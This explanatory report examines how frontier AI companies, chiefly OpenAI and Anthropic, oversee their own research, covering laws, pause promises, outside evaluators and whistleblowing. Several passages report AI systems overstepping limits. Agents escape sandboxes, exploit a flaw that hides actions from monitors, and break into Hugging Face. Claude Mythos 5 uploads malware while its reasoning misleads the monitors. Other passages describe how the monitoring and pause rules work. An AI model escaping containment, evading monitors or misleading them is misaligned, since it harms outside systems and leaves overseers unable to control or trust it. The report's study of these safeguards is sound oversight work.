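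Even evidence about containment goes out of date quickly. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet, though none that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a separate review from earlier in 2026. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they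 had not verified this. These tests are meant to find such weaknesses, but each discovery makes it harder to claim that none are left.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" in September, and in November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. Around the end of November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce them.

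The suggested measure of capability is also a problem. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity therefore suits pretraining, the more predictable stage, much better than RL. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss a large increase in capability, so it would have to rely mostly on the other evaluations.

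### What the law counts as research

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. This would fit a university model that never becomes a product, but hardly one that a company intends to sell. The other is broader and covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions. On its own, this would exempt most of the work in the first four rows of the classification above.

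The act's rules for general-purpose models limit that exemption. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which could be in the middle of a training run. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from developing the model, as well as from selling or using it. However, these duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market. A company that trained a model and kept it for its own researchers might avoid most of them, even if the training was just as dangerous.

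California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, deals with internal use more directly. It defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so employees' use doesn't count. But the largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their safeguards when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company, though the law doesn't define "extensively." They must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks. The law doesn't require anyone's approval before a training run.

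OpenAI reads its duties under the two laws fairly narrowly. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight. When it published the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

Those practices also distinguish development from deployment. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a "Critical" one also needs them during development. OpenAI's newer rules for training are stricter, but they are voluntary, and the company can withdraw them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to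 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That same month, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview.

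## Who can overrule a research team inside an AI company?

Managers at an AI company pay research teams, allocate their computing time and control their access to models, so they can stop a project even if the researchers object. A university is reluctant to interfere with a PI who brings in outside money, but research teams at an AI company don't have their own grants. Anthropic, for example, could discard three days of training because the model and the training tasks belonged to the company.

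Safety staff at an AI company have an advantage over a university's EHS office because they can take a dispute to someone the researchers have to obey, although that person usually wants the model finished too.

### Who decides on training and release?

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's dangers and makes recommendations. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

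OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the framework, if too much risk remains after safeguards, the company reduces that risk before deploying the model. If it accepts the risk, it records why, including what could later make the decision wrong. It "may" ask outside experts for advice but doesn't have to. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a further check on Astra. Before more employees could use the model, it had to go through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

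Anthropic had a similar arrangement under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that elects some of the directors.

OpenAI's safety panel only advises, while at Anthropic the officer responsible for the safety policy shared the decision with the chief executive.

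### A rule that favours stopping

OpenAI's 30-minute rule of August 2026 gives the staff on duty part of the authority to overrule a research team. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring covers RL training and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

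The rule is most useful when nobody is sure what has happened. At UCLA, Michael Wheatley knew that people were working without lab coats, and the work continued while he and Patrick Harran discussed when to meet. At OpenAI, work is supposed to stop when there is doubt, and an engineer on the night shift shouldn't have to persuade a senior researcher first.

The research team helps to judge the alarm, though, and OpenAI hasn't said who prevails if the teams disagree or how often an alarm has stopped a run. The company's actual pauses are better evidence that its managers will use their authority.

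The rule also works only if the monitors detect something. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that the company missed earlier signs of its agents escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

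Anthropic found a different weakness when it tested its monitors on its own incidents. In the most serious one, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reports that monitors that read this reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident because the reasoning misled them too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

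### Reassigning 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining or RL for a time to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer.

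The reassignment is good evidence that a company can make safety work a priority without waiting for each team to agree, whereas a university safety office could not reassign a professor's postdocs for three months. It is better evidence about product teams than about research teams, because Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers moved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* repeated the figure of 150 but relied on Anthropic's post and a company statement, so it isn't independent confirmation.

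The effort also had a large blind spot. Anthropic concluded afterwards that it had missed evaluations, above all those run by outside firms.

### Warnings that people dismissed

Anthropic's reviewers, who already had more RL environments than they could check, dismissed some valid automated warnings as false alarms. Some principal investigators similarly disputed the findings of university inspections.

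A PI who disputes a finding and a reviewer at Anthropic who dismisses a warning may have different reasons. The PI is defending his own laboratory, but Anthropic doesn't say whether its reviewers worked for the teams that built the environments. The reviewers may have had too many warnings to read, or seen so many false ones that they stopped taking them seriously. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. It would also help to have a second person recheck a sample of dismissed warnings, and to publish how many were valid.

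Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. The same outside partner built all the tests. In each one, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards against hacking, relied largely on the partner's configuration to contain them, and generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

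The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so there was time to intervene. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search of roughly 141,000 records missed it. In a similar case, Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company's configuration error, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

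At Texas Tech, too, several organisations had some responsibility for the explosives work, and none made sure the students had a written limit. A manager's authority over staff doesn't help much when the fault is in another company's computer and nobody has agreed who should check it. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor each run so they can end it if the model goes beyond the permitted limits.

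### Promises the company can rewrite

A chief executive can order a team to stop, but a company's own policy only weakly restrains the chief executive. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause training, which the company weakened in February 2026. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this is that if only the more careful company stops, the less careful ones take the lead. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Later that year it did pause some higher-risk training without having promised to, but nobody could have required it to.

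Anthropic had revised its policy before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would call for the fourth level. A company should be able to correct a policy it wrote before it understood the problem, but outsiders can't rely on a promise that the company can change shortly before it applies.

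California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety framework they publish. They can still change it, but must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. At OpenAI, executives and senior safety staff can propose changes, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the board's safety committee "for oversight", which may not require its approval.

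### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic announced the following month that it had started doing so. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six people from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction.

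Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
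- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest RL run and assess its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has substantial access, but less than an OpenAI employee has. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

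Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, who had worked with outside evaluators at OpenAI before the company fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not kept its promise. The published terms support that judgement, because evaluators who need permission to talk to most staff do not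 have employee-like access in any ordinary sense.

The earlier review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research shows why publication terms matter. Each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't reveal what it had removed. They assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, so their review doesn't show whether the 30-minute rule works.

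METR and the other evaluators are more independent than the members of a biosafety committee, who review their own colleagues' work. But they have less authority, because they can only publish their findings, while the committee can refuse an experiment. The companies also choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that publishes something damaging.

### Which checks are binding?

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. An independent board committee at each company would review the audits and make sure managers fixed the problems. On paper, this gives someone other than the chief executive a duty to act. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's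 AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump described it as "morally binding".

Most of this was still only planned in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They would aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, also the deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls.

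| Check | Position in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Weakened in February | No |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Introduced by August | No |
| METR's access at Anthropic | Began by 15 October | Only as an agreement with the company |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Agreements signed on 16 November | Only as agreements with the company |
| White House accord | First deadlines at the end of December | No |
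| California's SB 53 | OpenAI has published a framework under it | Yes |
| Illinois's audit law, SB 315 | OpenAI supports it | Yes |

Illinois's law makes outside audits a legal duty, so a company can't drop them by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI has also argued for national requirements. Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, conceded in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

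A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company misleads people about keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California makes a similar argument about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but if the state wins, a judge could order changes that OpenAI's executives could not reverse.

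## Do AI researchers face the same pressures as academic scientists?

In universities, students and postdocs hurry because they want results, complain when safety work takes time from research, and keep quiet because they depend on the PI. AI researchers have similar reasons to hurry and complain, but they depend on their employers in a different way. An AI company's managers can stop a training run, but they often rely on researchers to tell them something is wrong.

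### How easily can an AI researcher leave?

A graduate student who falls out with a PI may lose years of work, but an experienced AI researcher can often move to a rival company, because few people know how to train frontier models and companies compete hard to hire them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

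The table compares Zeki's ratio of hires to departures with older figures that Fortune (2025) reported from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire checked which people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later.

| Company | Still there after two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left |
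|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The last column is a poor measure of how long people stay, because a fast-growing company hires a lot of people however many leave. Zeki puts the average annual growth in research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If they grew at those rates in 2025, the number who left equaled about 7% of Anthropic's staff at the start of the year and about 21% of OpenAI's. SignalFire's figures imply that about 11% left Anthropic and 18% left OpenAI each year, so the two sources roughly agree.

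At SignalFire's retention rates, half of a group hired at the same time would still be at OpenAI after about three and a half years, and half would still be at Anthropic after about six. Most PhD students would have left their laboratory by then, so turnover doesn't look worse than in a university.

Growth may be a bigger problem. At Zeki's growth rates, about 60% of either company's research staff at the end of a year would have joined during that year. Many will have trained models elsewhere and know more than a first-year student, but they still have to learn which of their new team's habits are dangerous.

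Being able to leave also protects the researcher more than it protects anyone else, because the run continues after they leave and the team has lost the person most likely to object to it.

### What can still keep staff quiet

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which gives them something to lose by speaking out. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate, and that OpenAI has since dropped the policy. Shortly after the requirement became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking companies to stop using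 such agreements to block criticism about risk. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

Non-disparagement agreements are still in use. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, criticised Meta for enforcing one.

Shares can also keep employees quiet without any agreement, since a public warning might lower the value of their holdings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Most researchers who resigned over safety before him had worked for years and had presumably received their shares by the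 time they left.

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, protects some of these employees when they report serious AI risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to do so. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* reports that the law also restricts confidentiality agreements that would stop employees speaking publicly. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the state's labour code already protected workers who reported breaches of the law, but this didn't help much if a dangerous practice was legal. A proposed federal law had not passed by late January 2026.

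OpenAI's own policy grew from three pages to 13 that month. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI employees who report problems, called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. But the policy doesn't explain how to appeal against a decision, or promise the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. That may be reasonable for an investigation, but a training run can finish in less time, and a right to report a danger doesn't give an employee the authority to stop work.

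Staff seem to use unofficial routes. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures made between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI had found fewer named whistleblowers in almost a decade. Because AIWI selected the cases, they can't be used to estimate how often people speak up, but they suggest that many who do are afraid to give their names.

### Racing to release a model

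Scientific credit matters less in a company that won't let its researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, partly to keep competitors from using its research. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. For these researchers, the reward for speed is increasingly a better product, and the shares and status that go with it.

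A commercial race also differs from a scientific one because it doesn't end. A scientist who is beaten to a protein structure can't be first to discover it later, but an AI company that releases a model late can overtake its rival with the next one. This makes any single defeat less serious, but leaves no quiet period to catch up on safety work. Revenue also pays for chips, so a company that falls behind may have less computing power for its next attempt. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations around a trillion dollars, and that they could lose customers if they paused for too long.

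Employees have described this pressure for years. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) describes a US government-commissioned study that found significant safety concerns among staff at leading companies. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that new models arrived every couple of weeks and that work to make them safe might not keep up.

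Coxon's testimony is more mixed. He told Axios that companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners", but also that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he had been there for only four months. He also thought people there sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped to justify pushing on. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed similarly overestimated how much they would lose by publishing second. If AI researchers also exaggerate how much they would lose by coming second, they will hurry more than the race requires.

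Testimony can show that staff feel rushed, but not that anyone shortened a safety test as a result. The clearest evidence that development has moved faster than safety work is Anthropic's admission that in spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, but this doesn't show that competition was the reason. A company could test whether competition has this effect by recording how many days its evaluators got before each release and checking whether they got fewer when a competitor had just released a model.

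### What monitoring costs a research team

OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model, not to update its parameters. OpenAI said the percentage varied substantially between workloads.

Suppose a team with a fixed amount of computing power uses three-quarters of it to run models and a quarter to update them. Monitoring then adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models, or 15% to the total, so the team can do about 13% less research. These proportions are invented, but they show why a researcher might object to monitoring even if it takes none of their time.

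Laboratory safety burdens a PI mostly by taking time, and it seems to take little. At OpenAI, safety took a noticeable share of the computing power that researchers compete for. The delays may have annoyed researchers more than the loss of computing power. In mid-August, many research workloads using Astra were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Researchers could do little but wait, like a professor at Eastern waiting for a new fume hood.

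The burden of OpenAI's new monitoring is easier to defend than that of a swipe test in a laboratory that gave up radioactive materials years ago. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and OpenAI required the monitoring only for its more capable models, mainly when they used tools. But the phrase "great cost and delays" came from OpenAI, which had a reason to show how seriously it took the problem, and readers can't tell from it whether researchers thought the work was worthwhile.

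### The NeurIPS impact statements

Machine-learning researchers argued earlier over a much smaller burden. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a broader impact statement on ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Authors could say that this didn't apply to their work.

Some researchers welcomed the requirement as a prompt to think about harm. Others complained that they had no training in predicting social consequences, or that a theorem was too far from practical application for such predictions to mean much. Many of the statements were short and general.

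NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist that covers possible harms and matters such as reproducibility. Authors must fill it in, but they can answer "no" or "not applicable" and explain why. The conference also sends some papers to ethics reviewers.

The complaints, which resemble those from PIs who thought a biosafety form didn't fit their work, had some merit. A paragraph written after the experiments are finished can't make them safer, though it might influence the next project. The episode is weak evidence that AI researchers resist oversight in general. Many disliked an exercise that often changed only what they wrote, which is different from refusing to let someone monitor a dangerous run.

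### Does the July 2026 letter show that researchers want oversight?

The best evidence against widespread resistance is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, the letter didn't ask anyone to stop or pause.

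akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list of signatories that day under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 1,134 people. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and people who work directly on pretraining and RL. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

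Most frontier lab employees didn't sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quoted a rough count, based on LinkedIn profiles, that put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He found xAI conspicuously missing. Those who didn't sign may not all have disagreed, since the letter was only a day old and some may not have seen it. The signatories included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers.

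Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic needed little courage to sign the letter, because both companies endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared their employer, and others may just have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers. Earlier in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter calling for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to do military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* described its language as unusually blunt. That letter is better evidence that staff will oppose their managers, though it concerned customers' use of AI rather than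 checks on research.

Wanting rules for the industry is also different from accepting a check on one's own work. In the earlier illustration of a race between two laboratories, a PI gains from a rule that binds both but loses from one that binds only the PI's own laboratory. The letter similarly describes the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases citing competitors. Senior people at all four signed the letter. They aren't necessarily hypocrites, but we can't infer from a signature whether someone would accept a reviewer's decision to delay their own run.

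Anthropic distinguishes between pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments, and pacing inside a company. The second kind means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, and it doesn't require competitors to agree.

Some signatories wanted more scrutiny of their employers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for companies to be more open about training, internal use and safeguards. His colleague Geoff Penington wrote that he used to wish "big training wins" were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. Penington's remark does not seem to be a complaint about interference from a safety office.

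A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses that did affect their own researchers. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI had started halting runs right after the attack on Hugging Face, before the letter appeared. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

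### What staff surveys could add

No frontier AI company appears to have published a survey of its own safety culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentioned surveying employees, and xAI planned to ask them to forecast AI progress, not whether they felt able to report a danger. The Future of Life Institute sends questionnaires to the companies, but this has a similar weakness to asking a PI, rather than the students, whether a lab follows its safety rules.

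*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with AIWI's founder, reported that most employees AIWI had surveyed didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. In mid-2026 AIWI was collecting answers to a new anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. AIWI doesn't plan to use it to compare companies, and people who already worry about safety may be more likely to respond.

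A more useful survey would invite everyone on the research teams and ask about particular events, such as whether they had noticed a safety problem in the past six months and not reported it, or whether anyone had shortened a test to meet a release date. METR could ask these questions at Anthropic, where it already has staff and the company can't veto its findings.
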